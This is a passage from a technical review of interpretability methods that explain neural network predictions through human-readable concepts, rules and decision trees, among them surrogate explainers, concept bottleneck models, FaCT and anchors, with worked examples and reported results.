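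Minimizing the squared difference between the two sides, the obvious training objective, leaves the weights badly underdetermined. Suppose the network's score is 6, b is 0 and three concepts have strengths of 2, 3 and 1. Weights of (3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1) all give exactly 6, so the loss is zero each time. In practice, the explainer tended to rely on a few concepts and ignore others that were strongly present.

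Chen and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which penalises weights that differ from a rough first guess. The guess for each concept comes from the network's gradients, which show how much its score would change if that concept were slightly stronger. Because the guess is crude, the penalty weakens during training. Its strength is β/√t, where β is a constant and t counts the passes through the training data, so by the hundredth pass it has a tenth of its original strength. The explainer starts from a sensible spread of weights and then adjusts them to match the scores. The method no longer treats the network as a black box, because computing the gradients requires access to its internals.

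In networks that recognise animals, the extra loss spread the contributions over many more concepts. Each concept was one of 256 or 512 internal units that respond to animal parts. The explainers also classified animals about as well as the original networks, with 95.6% accuracy against 95.4% for one of the four network designs. On faces, however, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.9% when an explainer had to reproduce a network's prediction of "attractive" from 39 other attributes, such as a goatee. Chen and colleagues treat such gaps as a measure of what the chosen concepts can't represent.

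*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attaches a concept-based "wrapper" to the last internal layer of a frozen network. The training losses require absent concepts to have no effect on the wrapper's output and the effects of present concepts to add up to the correct answer. An optional loss directly forces importance to spread across concepts by requiring each of k present concepts to account for at least 1/k of the total effect. If the effects all push in the same direction and add up to the total, their shares must be equal, so the explanation would report an importance that training had fixed in advance. The wrapper also learns from correct answers rather than from the frozen network's outputs, and Rountree and colleagues state that the effects they measure are the wrapper's own.

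### Finding the concepts automatically

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SurroCBM*, avoid labelling concepts altogether. Their surrogate contains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses each image into a few numbers and the other redraws the image from them. Each number is a candidate concept. For each classifier to be explained, a mask of zeros and ones selects the concepts it needs, and a decision tree turns these into a prediction. The objective is

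(reconstruction loss) + λ₁ · (imitation loss) + λ₂ · (explainability loss).

The reconstruction loss makes the concepts cover the content of the images. The explainability loss penalises statistical dependence between concepts, the number of concepts the mask lets through, and the complexity of the tree.

To name a concept, a person changes its number, redraws the image and sees what changed. Pan and colleagues used images of three handwritten digits, each 0, 1 or 5. Changing one number turned the third digit from 0 to 5 and then to 1, so they named that concept "third digit". For a classifier that detected whether the last two digits were equal, the surrogate correctly identified the two relevant concepts, and an 8-node tree matched the classifier on 88% of images. For the sum of the three digits, a 27-node tree matched only 52%. Further training on images the surrogate had generated raised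 these figures to 94% and 73%.

These trees are harder to read than the bedroom tree. Each node tests a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single concept, and the tree for equal digits used two separate regions to cover the case of two fives when one would have been enough. Three clean digits are also an easy case for automatic discovery, because everything that varies apart from handwriting has an obvious name.

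For text, a language model can propose the concepts. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, explain the verdicts of language models that check requests for harmful content. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. A second model suggested concepts for and against the verdict, and a further check kept only those supported by the words that had influenced the judge most. The explanation was that the judge found the question "harmful" because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context". Gajcin and colleagues then merge many such explanations into rules that can imitate the judge. The rules' fidelity to one judge ranged from 71% to 98% across seven collections of requests.

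### Concepts that affect one another

ConceptDistil treats the concepts as separate influences on the score, but a suspicious device may make a suspicious delivery more likely. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) arranges the concepts in a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects and end at the black box's score. Experts can draw the graph, or an algorithm can infer it from data. Each concept's logit is the sum of a constant, a term computed from the input and specific to that concept, and a weighted sum of the logits of its causes. *DiConStruct* calculates a concept's contribution by setting it to present or absent, cutting the arrows leading into it and recomputing the score.

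The objective combines ConceptDistil's two losses with a third loss that pushes the concepts' individual terms to be statistically independent. If these terms were dependent, something outside the graph would probably be influencing several concepts at once. In one transaction from the same retailer, "suspicious device" contributed most to the fraud score, and the lack of a good customer history made the fraud-related concepts more likely.

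Moreira and colleagues also tested the method on a network that detects warblers in bird photographs. With the same arrow weights for every photograph, the surrogate's closeness was 94.3%, compared with 96.3% for an imitator that was not restricted to concepts. With separate weights for each photograph, the surrogate's closeness was 98.8%. It beat the unrestricted imitator in this case because the network that sets the separate weights receives the black box's score as an input, and that score is what the surrogate is supposed to predict. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes 94.3% the more informative result.

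### The same answers for different reasons

The main objection to imitation is that two models can agree on every available input and still work differently. Suppose beds and pillows always appear together in a collection of photographs. A surrogate that relies on beds will perfectly imitate a network that relies on pillows, but its explanations will name the wrong concept. The two models' predictions would differ only on a photograph that showed one without the other.

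Explainers with similar classification accuracy can differ in how well they estimate each concept's contribution. Chen and colleagues compared their explainer, which was trained with the extra loss, with one trained on imitation alone, using networks that recognise dogs. The two explainers' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other for all four network designs. To check the estimated contributions, the researchers switched off the network's units for each body part and recorded how much the score fell. The estimates were off by 16.4% of the average score with imitation alone and by 8.9% with the extra loss.

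*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can explain closed ones, reports a wider gap. On a set of yes-or-no questions, agreement in predictions was 0.719, but agreement about which words mattered was only 0.168. These were whole language models rather than concept-based surrogates, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but surrogates with six concepts probably have this problem too.

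One reply is to compare the models' reasons as well as their answers. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The first runs the same explanation method on both models and counts how many of the most important input features they share. The second compares the changes to the input that would flip each model's prediction. Both checks work on closed models and would catch the surrogate that relies on beds when the network relies on pillows. But they may miss a difference when both models rely on the same region of a photograph, one for its colour and the other for its shape.

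Another reply is to train and test the surrogate on inputs where the concepts vary independently. Pan and colleagues' generated images partly do this by keeping the concepts relevant to a classifier fixed and varying the others at random. A surrogate that relied on an irrelevant concept would make mistakes on these images. But the images can only separate concepts that the surrogate has already discovered.

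Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, use the surrogate to correct the original network. They train the surrogate to imitate a network on a few classes that the network confuses, such as sword lilies and bougainvilleas. They then delete the concepts that cause the surrogate's mistakes, and retrain the network to match the edited surrogate. In six comparisons, this raised the network's accuracy by an average of 0.72 percentage points, compared with 0.30 when they deleted random concepts. The difference may be evidence that the surrogate's reasons are related to the network's, but the edited surrogate could also be a better teacher because Xiong and colleagues use the correct labels to decide which concepts to delete. Their method also uses the network's hidden layers, and the surrogate imitated the network much worse when they included all classes.

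Another, more modest defense of imitation is that the concepts can be useful even if their contributions are wrong. ConceptDistil's list of concepts describes the transaction rather than the model, so an analyst can still use it to decide whether to block a payment, but the list isn't enough for someone auditing the model.

A surrogate that imitates a network closely may still be a poor guide to the outcomes the network was trained to predict. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate to imitate it from the same inputs, without concepts. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. On the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, below the 0.78 of a linear model trained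 directly on the costs. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed evidently included much of what made the network accurate. The surrogate may also have copied systematic errors in the network's predictions. An explanation of the network should reproduce such errors, but they would make the surrogate's weights unreliable as facts about insurance.

Eshbaugh found that a surrogate can even predict more accurately than the network it imitates. He trained a network on Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas, with an R² of about 0.65. It predicted actual prices less accurately than the network in middle-income areas, but more accurately in high-income areas, where the network had become unreliable.

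## Building the concepts into the network

A surrogate can match a network's outputs for the wrong reasons because it is a separate model. A network that computes its output from concept scores avoids this problem, because the explanation is a step in its own computation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for models that are interpretable from the start, and warns that trying to explain black boxes in healthcare, criminal justice and similar fields is likely to "perpetuate bad practices". Concepts are one way to build an interpretable model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists four others, including rules and comparison with typical examples.

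*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) adds a practical reason to build concepts into the network, which is that people can then correct them. Suppose a model grades the arthritis in a knee x-ray, and a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image. She wants to correct the model and see whether the grade changes. An ordinary network has no place to enter the correction. A concept direction may detect bone spurs well, but it is unclear how to change the network's activations so that only the bone spur changes. If the model computes its grade from concept scores, she can overwrite the bone spur score and have the model recompute the grade.

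Her edit shows how the model uses its bone spur score, not what would happen to the patient without bone spurs. For example, swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, but correcting a wrong swelling score can still make the model's grade more accurate.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a weighted sum like the one in the bedroom example and let the weights depend on the input:

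f(x) = θ₁(x) · h₁(x) + θ₂(x) · h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x) · hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i, and a neural network computes its weight θᵢ(x). The sum is itself the classifier, whereas ConceptDistil and Chen and colleagues' explainer use a nearly identical sum to imitate another model. Freely changing weights are a danger in all three, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that such weights make their model no more interpretable than any deep network.

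Their remedy is a penalty on weights that change quickly near an input:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

The first term, ∇ₓf(x), is the rate at which the output actually changes with the input. Jₕ(x) holds the rates at which the concept scores change with the input, so the second term is the rate at which the output would change if the weights stayed fixed. Suppose the input is a single number that also serves as the only concept score, and the weight always equals the score. At a score of 3, the weight is 3 and the output is 9. Judging by the weight, the output should rise three times as fast as the score. But the output is the square of the score, so it rises six times as fast, and the penalty is 3. A constant weight of 3 would give the same output at this score with no penalty.

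The full training objective is

(classification loss) + λ · (stability penalty) + ξ · (reconstruction loss),

where λ and ξ set the balance. The reconstruction loss is there because the model finds its own concepts with an autoencoder, which must be able to redraw the input from the concept scores. A further constraint keeps most scores near zero. People then interpret each concept by looking at the inputs that score highest on it. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to the diagonal stroke of a 7 and another to stylised 2s.

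The penalty only concerns small changes. It makes a weight a fair guide to how the output would change if a diagonal stroke were slightly fainter, but gives much less assurance about the effect of removing the stroke. The concepts such a network finds may also differ from the ones its users have in mind. Koh and colleagues trained a self-explaining network on knee x-rays and tried to read ten clinical concepts from its activations. The average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for networks trained on those concepts.

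### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues' own method is to resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept. As before, h is the part of the network up to that layer and g is the rest, but h(x) now holds the concept scores. The training data must include labels for both the concepts and the output. The joint version of the training minimises

L_task(g(h(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(hⱼ(x), cⱼ),

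added up over all training examples. The first loss compares the output with its correct value y, and the second compares each concept score with its label cⱼ. With λ near 0 the concept labels hardly matter, and the result is an ordinary network.

In sequential training, h first learns to predict the concept labels, and g then learns to predict the output from h's scores. In independent training, g learns from the correct concept labels instead, and receives h's imperfect scores only when the model is in use. The difference matters when h makes regular mistakes. If h gives a bed covered in coats a score of only 0.4, a sequentially trained g can learn that 0.4 often means a bed, but an independently trained g can't, because it was trained only on zeros and ones. Joint training can also change the bed score itself if that helps to predict the room.

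Koh and colleagues tested the three versions on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts and severity grades from 0 to 3. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| | Error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

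The knee errors are root mean square errors, so lower is better in both columns. The concepts helped slightly on knees, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists use these features to assign the grade. All three versions lost accuracy on birds.

Bottleneck models made fewer errors than an ordinary network in another experiment. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, while the joint and independent bottleneck models each misclassified 48%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a poor predictor of it.

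### Correcting the concepts

Koh and colleagues tested corrections by replacing predicted concept scores with the correct values from the data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, because its second part had learned from correct values.

Corrections can also make predictions worse. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, entering the true concept values slightly increased the error on knees, because the unit labelled "bone spur" had come to measure something other than bone spurs and the rest of the model had adapted to that. More surprisingly, corrections helped less when the second part was a weighted sum, which is easier to read, than when it was a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

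*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin lesion that the model wrongly classified as basal cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer. The explanation listed the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which the lesion did not have. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections to concept scores on the whole ImageNet test set. Their model raised its scores for the concepts that an object detector had found in each image. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The change fixed 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct predictions wrong. When they shuffled the concept labels, so that the model raised as many scores but for the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 81.08%.

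This gain probably overstates what a user could achieve. When Shi and colleagues labelled the training images, they limited the detector to concepts associated with each image's correct class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, the corrections also contained information about the correct class, and the shuffled control would not reveal this. Koh and colleagues' bird experiment has a similar weakness, because they gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. The corrections did not come from a person in either experiment.

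### A gate for each input

A user can read the whole list of concepts when there are ten, but models for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, often have thousands. The usual solution is to set most of the weights to zero, which leaves each class with a short list, but different classes use different concepts. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that, counting the concepts used for any class, a model built this way used practically all of its 3,000 concepts on every image.

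They therefore put a gate between the concepts and the classifier:

π(x) = max(0, s(x) − o)

Here s(x) holds the concept scores, which measure how closely the image's activation aligns with each concept direction, and o holds one learned threshold per concept. With scores of 0.9 for bed, 0.6 for lamp and 0.1 for sink, and a threshold of 0.2 for each, the gate outputs 0.7, 0.4 and 0, so the sink contributes nothing, whatever its weight. Different concepts can exceed their thresholds in different images, although the thresholds themselves are fixed.

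The training objective is

L(Wπ(x) + b, y) + λ₁ · R(π(x)) + λ₂ · R(W),

where W holds the weights and b the constants. The penalty R is mostly the sum of absolute values, as in a sparse autoencoder. Applied to π(x), it limits the concepts used for an image, and applied to W, it limits those used for a class. Because the classifier tended to rely too much on a single concept, Schrodi and colleagues also switched off a random fifth of the concepts at each training step.

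On ImageNet the gate let through an average of 21 concepts per image. Accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 79.6% without the gate and 80.9% for the original network. The concepts come from non-negative matrix factorisation, as in CRAFT, so someone still has to name them.

### One question at a time

Information pursuit chooses concepts in sequence, as in a game of twenty questions. Each concept becomes a question about the image, and the algorithm picks the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about the class the most, given the answers so far:

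next question = the q that maximises I(q(X); Y | answers so far)

I is the mutual information between the answer q(X) and the class Y. It equals the expected fall in the entropy of Y, a measure of uncertainty in bits, once the answer is known. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a bedroom, an office, a kitchen or a bathroom, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Only kitchens and bathrooms have a sink, only bedrooms have a bed, and only kitchens have a stove. Asking about the sink splits the classes in half and yields 1 bit. Asking about the bed or the stove yields 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, so the sink question comes first. If there is no sink, the stove question yields 0 bits, while the bed question yields 1 bit and identifies the room. For a bedroom, the explanation is that the photograph shows no sink but does show a bed.

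In practice the algorithm stops when the entropy falls below a chosen limit or after a fixed number of questions. A user can also see how the class probabilities shift after each answer, whereas a bottleneck model presents all its contributions at once.

Computing the mutual information exactly requires a model of how all the answers and classes vary together, which is impractical for images. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) builds on a version that trains two networks instead. The querier takes the questions and answers so far and picks the next question, and the classifier predicts the class from all the answers. Both learn by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and those the classifier gives after the new answer. Training starts with random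 sets of answered questions, because an untrained querier chooses badly, and later uses sets the querier chose. With unlimited capacity, the two networks would select the same questions as the exact algorithm.

The questions may be poor, so Kolek and colleagues let training change them. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space. Each question is a vector that training can move, but the method always replaces it with the nearest vector belonging to an actual phrase, so that every question remains readable. The method then answers each question by using CLIP to compare the phrase with the image.

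Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, allow smaller moves and don't require the moved vector to match a phrase. They prove that even slightly misplaced concept vectors can make predictions worse, by an amount that grows with the square of the displacement. Their method moves each vector to improve the predictions, but no further than a set distance ρ from where it started. It takes the concepts whose vectors align best with the image, rather than choosing them in sequence. On four of five image collections it was more accurate than an earlier form of information pursuit and a bottleneck model, and it ran about ten times faster. The choice of ρ needs care because a vector that began as "striped" may mean something else if it moves far enough.

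The order of the questions reflects only which answers are most informative on average, so the list is not a record of step-by-step reasoning, even though it looks like one. CLIP processes the whole image before the first question.

### A prover, a verifier and an adversary

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) uses three networks named after characters in Arthurian legend. Merlin, the prover, selects a fixed number of concepts from the image's list (32 for ImageNet). Arthur, the verifier, must predict the class from those concepts alone or abstain. Morgana, the adversary, also selects concepts, but to make Arthur's prediction wrong.

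Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Merlin might select "lamp" for every bedroom, for example, and Arthur might learn to answer "bedroom" whenever it received "lamp". The predictions would be accurate, but the lamp would be a signal rather than a reason. Offices have lamps too, so Morgana can select "lamp" for an office and cause an error. Arthur's training objective counts such errors:

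L_Arthur = (1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana

L_Merlin is Arthur's prediction loss on Merlin's selections, and L_Morgana is its loss on Morgana's. Merlin learns to reduce L_Merlin, while Morgana learns to increase L_Morgana. The number γ sets how much Arthur's resistance to Morgana counts relative to its accuracy. After training, only Merlin and Arthur are used.

Turan and colleagues report completeness and soundness. Completeness is Arthur's accuracy when given Merlin's concepts, and is unrelated to Yeh and colleagues' completeness score. Soundness is how often Arthur is either correct or abstains when given Morgana's concepts. A verifier that always abstained would have perfect soundness, so soundness means little without completeness.

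On ImageNet, soundness was 99.9% and accuracy was 67.0%. The same game played with pixels instead of concepts was only 35.1% accurate. The method did best on COCOLogic, a collection of photographs whose classes follow logical rules about the objects in them. Its accuracy there was 75.4%, compared with 58.8% for a bottleneck model with a weighted sum and 65.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Under certain conditions, high completeness and soundness guarantee that Merlin's concepts carry a minimum amount of information about the class. But two of the quantities in those conditions can't generally be estimated from data, and Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for their method rather than something they measured. Because Arthur is a neural network, the explanation also shows a user only which 32 concepts Arthur received, not how they combine or how much each one contributed to the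 prediction.

### Exact contributions from any layer

In an ordinary network, a logit is easy to divide among concepts only at the last layer. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a type of network in which the concept contributions from any layer add up to the logit.

Its layers, called B-cos layers, have no constants. One unit with a weight vector w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

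where cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, and B is a fixed number above 1. Take B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (4, 3). Then w · x is 4.8, the cosine is 0.96 and the output is 4.608. For this particular input, 0.96 is just a number, so one can multiply the weights by it to get (0.576, 0.768). The output is now a weighted sum, and each of the two inputs contributes 2.304. A stack of such layers also reduces to a single weighted sum for any given input.

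FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder, again without constants, at a chosen layer of a trained B-cos network. The later layers receive only the activation that the autoencoder rebuilds from its concepts, so FaCT needs no error term like the one Ameisen and colleagues had to add for language models. However, FaCT is a new model, and its explanations apply to its own outputs, which can differ from those of the original network.

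In FaCT, each logit is exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions, and each concept score is exactly the sum of contributions from the pixels. In one photograph, the colour yellow accounted for 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. The method can also show how much a concept in an early layer contributes to one in a later layer. For example, a "curve" concept supplied 2.9% of a later "wheel" concept. All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When FaCT classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both logits.

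An exact sum is only one way of dividing the output. In the example above, the two inputs contribute equally, but setting the first to 0 lowers the output by 2.688 and setting the second to 0 lowers it by 3.168, because each removal also changes the cosine. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of contribution, largest first. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ranked the same concepts by sensitivity or by the Sobol indices that CRAFT uses. With up to 16,384 concepts, even a rough estimate of the Sobol indices took more than 32,000 runs per image.

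Some of the fall occurred because a few concepts at early layers were active in every image, and deleting them ruined the predictions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts encode the average activation. When they repeated the test without deleting them, FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking. But users learn little about a particular image from a concept that is present in every image.

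In the main comparison, FaCT lost less than 3 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy compared with the same B-cos network without concepts, at every layer and for all three network designs. On bird photographs it lost less than 1 point. Processing 50,000 images took at most 112 seconds, compared with 104 without concepts.

The researchers used DINOv2, a separate vision model, to check whether each concept picks out the same kind of thing in different images. They took DINOv2's representations of the pixels that activated the concept in each image, measured how similar these were across images, and subtracted the similarity for randomly placed regions. The average score was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the individual channels of the B-cos network. At a middle layer of another network design, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11.

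Finally, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were, from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that most strongly activated each one. They rated FaCT's concepts well above the B-cos channels. Every volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the DINOv2 measure, strongly so for 20 of them. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and raised the rating of a concept for upward curves by 2.5 points. But the comparison focused on concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and concepts selected for low ratings would probably score somewhat higher with new raters even without highlighting. Some of FaCT's concepts remained hard to interpret, and it is not known whether a model could do without them and stay as accurate.

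### The cost in accuracy

The usual objection to these designs is that they make worse predictions. The table gives recent results on ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy without concepts | Accuracy with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues, about 5 concepts per decision | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues, average over limits of 5 to 30 | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, trained on ImageNet | 83.9% | 81.9% |
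| Shi and colleagues, not trained on ImageNet | 75.3% | 66.1% |
| Turan and colleagues | 76.0% | 67.0% |

The loss in accuracy has shrunk to 2 to 4 points for the better models trained on ImageNet. A bottleneck method from 2023 reached only 62.2% with the same limit of about 5 concepts. De Santis and colleagues got most of the improvement by changing where the concepts come from. Earlier methods often asked a language model which concepts should matter for each class. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from an ordinary network, has GPT-4.1 name them and label about 1,000 images for each, and trains a bottleneck model on those labels. The 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost a little over $400, or about $0.16 each.

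The loss of accuracy is larger when the concepts don't suit the task. Shi and colleagues' model can classify images into classes it never trained on by converting the class name into concept scores and comparing them with the image's scores. With a general list of 15,000 concepts, it identified 36.3% of birds correctly, compared with 62.3% for CLIP, the model it builds on. Shi and colleagues suggest that the list lacked the details that distinguish bird species.

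One reply is that some loss is worth accepting if users can find and correct mistakes. Another is that there may be no loss, as with the knee x-rays, where the concepts define the task. A small loss can be misleading, because concept scores may carry information other than the named concept, which researchers call leakage. De Santis and colleagues found that models whose concepts were random words did far better than chance.

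### The part that detects the concepts

A bottleneck model makes its last step readable, but the network that produces the concept scores is as opaque as before. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of all such models. If the score labeled "bed" actually responds to pillows, the explanation will be misleading even though the arithmetic in the last step is correct.

One way to check the scores is to compare them with concept labels on new images. On ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues' model scored an image with a given concept higher than one without it 89% of the time. But GPT-4.1 supplied those labels, so some may be wrong. Even perfect labels would not reveal that the score for "bed" depends on pillows if every bed in the test images had a pillow. Koh and colleagues make the same point about their own tests.

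FaCT offers a partial answer because it traces each concept score back to the pixels exactly. A user can see, for example, that a score came from the pillows rather than the bed frame. But even when the map highlights the right region, it doesn't show what the network detected there, a long-standing criticism of heatmaps that applies to concepts as well as predictions. Tracing the concept to simpler ones in an earlier layer helps, but those need explaining too.

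The best defence is probably that the opaque part now predicts something a person can judge more easily. A radiologist may not know at a glance how severe a case of arthritis is, but she can judge from the x-ray whether the joint space is narrow. If the model's score for that concept is wrong, she can overrule it without knowing why. This only works if a person can check the concept in the input. De Santis and colleagues found that language models had proposed "warm to the touch" as a concept for photographs of skin lesions, which a photograph can't show.

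## Stating the reason as a rule or a tree

A radiologist who agrees with every concept score in a knee x-ray model still needs to know how the model combines them. If the model adds up weighted scores, she can see this from the weights, but some combinations can't be expressed as weights. For example, a classifier of film reviews might treat "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. Suppose a weighted sum could do the same, with one weight per word, a constant, and totals that are positive for positive reviews and negative for negative ones. The totals for "good" and "not bad" would add up to the three weights plus twice the constant, and so would the totals for "bad" and "not good". The first sum has to be positive and the second negative, so no such weights exist. A rule can express the combination directly, such as "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', it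 is positive".

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) argues on these grounds that methods which score features cannot explain how a network combines them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, raise a practical problem with their earlier method, LIME. For the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive weight. That was right for this sentence, but a reader who applied it to "not good" would predict the wrong answer, and the list of weights doesn't show where each weight applies. A rule states its conditions, so a reader can tell whether it applies to a new case. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, chose rules because they wanted explanations close to the language of reasoning, which they take to be logic.

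The argument is weaker when the model ends in a weighted sum, because the weights describe the combination exactly and a rule loses information, as it did in the bedroom example. Rules made of simple thresholds can also be clumsy, since they can follow a slanted boundary between two classes only in steps. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, found that existing rule-based methods gave overcomplicated explanations for classifiers with such boundaries.

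### Conditions that hold the prediction in place

The earliest of these methods work on raw features, such as the words of a text or the columns of a table. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the input, that is almost enough by itself to fix the prediction. To test a candidate, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features it mentions and change the others at random. In a text, they replace the other words with similar words of the same part of speech. Two numbers describe the result, where x is the original input, z is a randomly altered one and f is the model:

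precision = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the conditions

coverage = probability that z satisfies the conditions

An anchor must reach a chosen precision, usually 0.95, and the method searches for the one with the largest coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives an example from restaurant reviews, in which a four-word anchor had a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The model almost certainly classifies a review containing all four words as positive, and the combination isn't very rare.

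The bedroom classifier, written as "bed and (lamp or no sink)", illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a bed, a lamp and a sink each appear in half of the altered photographs, independently of one another. The condition "bed" then has a coverage of 0.5 but a precision of only 0.75, because a quarter of the photographs with a bed have a sink and no lamp. "Bed and no sink" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, so it is an anchor. If only one altered photograph in twenty has a sink, the precision of "bed" rises to 0.975, and "bed" alone becomes an anchor, even though the classifier is the same. An anchor therefore depends on how the method alters the input as well as on the model.

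The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method can't try them all. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. Measuring each candidate's precision takes many runs of the model. To reduce the number of runs, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice between candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and a pull means altering the input once under that rule and checking whether the prediction stays the same. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible precisions for each candidate. It samples the current leader and its strongest rival until the top of the rival's range is no more than 0.1 above the bottom of the leader's.

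A single bad early choice could ruin the result, so the search keeps the ten best rules at each length. It drops any rule that covers less than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can only reduce coverage. The search always ends, since a rule that lists every feature of the input fixes the prediction. In 2018, each explanation took a few seconds to a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and reusing them for later inputs.

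Some anchors are revealing because they are short. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a model that answers questions about pictures "What animal is featured in this picture?", and it correctly answered "dog". The anchor for that answer was the word "What". The model also answered "dog" when they asked what floor was featured in the picture.

They then tested whether people could apply anchors to new cases. Twenty-six students who had studied machine learning saw explanations of a model's predictions and had to predict its output on other inputs, or answer "I don't know". One task was to predict whether a model would classify a person's income as above $50,000. After one LIME explanation, the students answered 89% of the cases and got 68% of those right. After one anchor, they answered only 43%, but every answer was right, and they took 13 seconds per case instead of 28.5. Over all cases, students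 gave more correct answers with LIME than with anchors, about 61% against 43%, but they also gave 28% wrong answers. The anchor mostly helped them recognize when not to answer. After two explanations, precision on this task was similar (90% with LIME and 87% with anchors), but on a task about reoffending it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME.

Anchors are least helpful for borderline predictions. The income model gave one man only a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor included nine of his twelve attributes, among them his country, race, sex and occupation. A rule that narrow applies to almost nobody else and shows little except that the prediction was close. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be the better choice in such cases. They also note that two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same new case, although they consider this unlikely.

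A rule tailored to one input isn't necessarily more general or reliable than one from a model that imitates the whole classifier. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) compared anchors with rules from a single small decision tree that imitated an income classifier across all inputs. With a required precision of 0.95, the anchors averaged a precision of 0.93 and covered 17% of cases. The rules from a tree of depth 3 averaged 0.98 and covered 69%. But the tree gave a sufficiently confident rule for only 70 of the 100 people, while the anchor method produced a rule for all of them, so the two averages describe different groups.

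### A tree around one input

LORE, a method by Guidotti and colleagues, also explains one decision at a time, but it adds what would have to change for the model to decide differently. It works on tabular data, such as loan applications, and needs only to query the model. It first generates about a thousand artificial cases similar to the one being explained. The model gives half of them the same decision as the original case and half a different one. LORE then fits a decision tree to the model's decisions on these cases.

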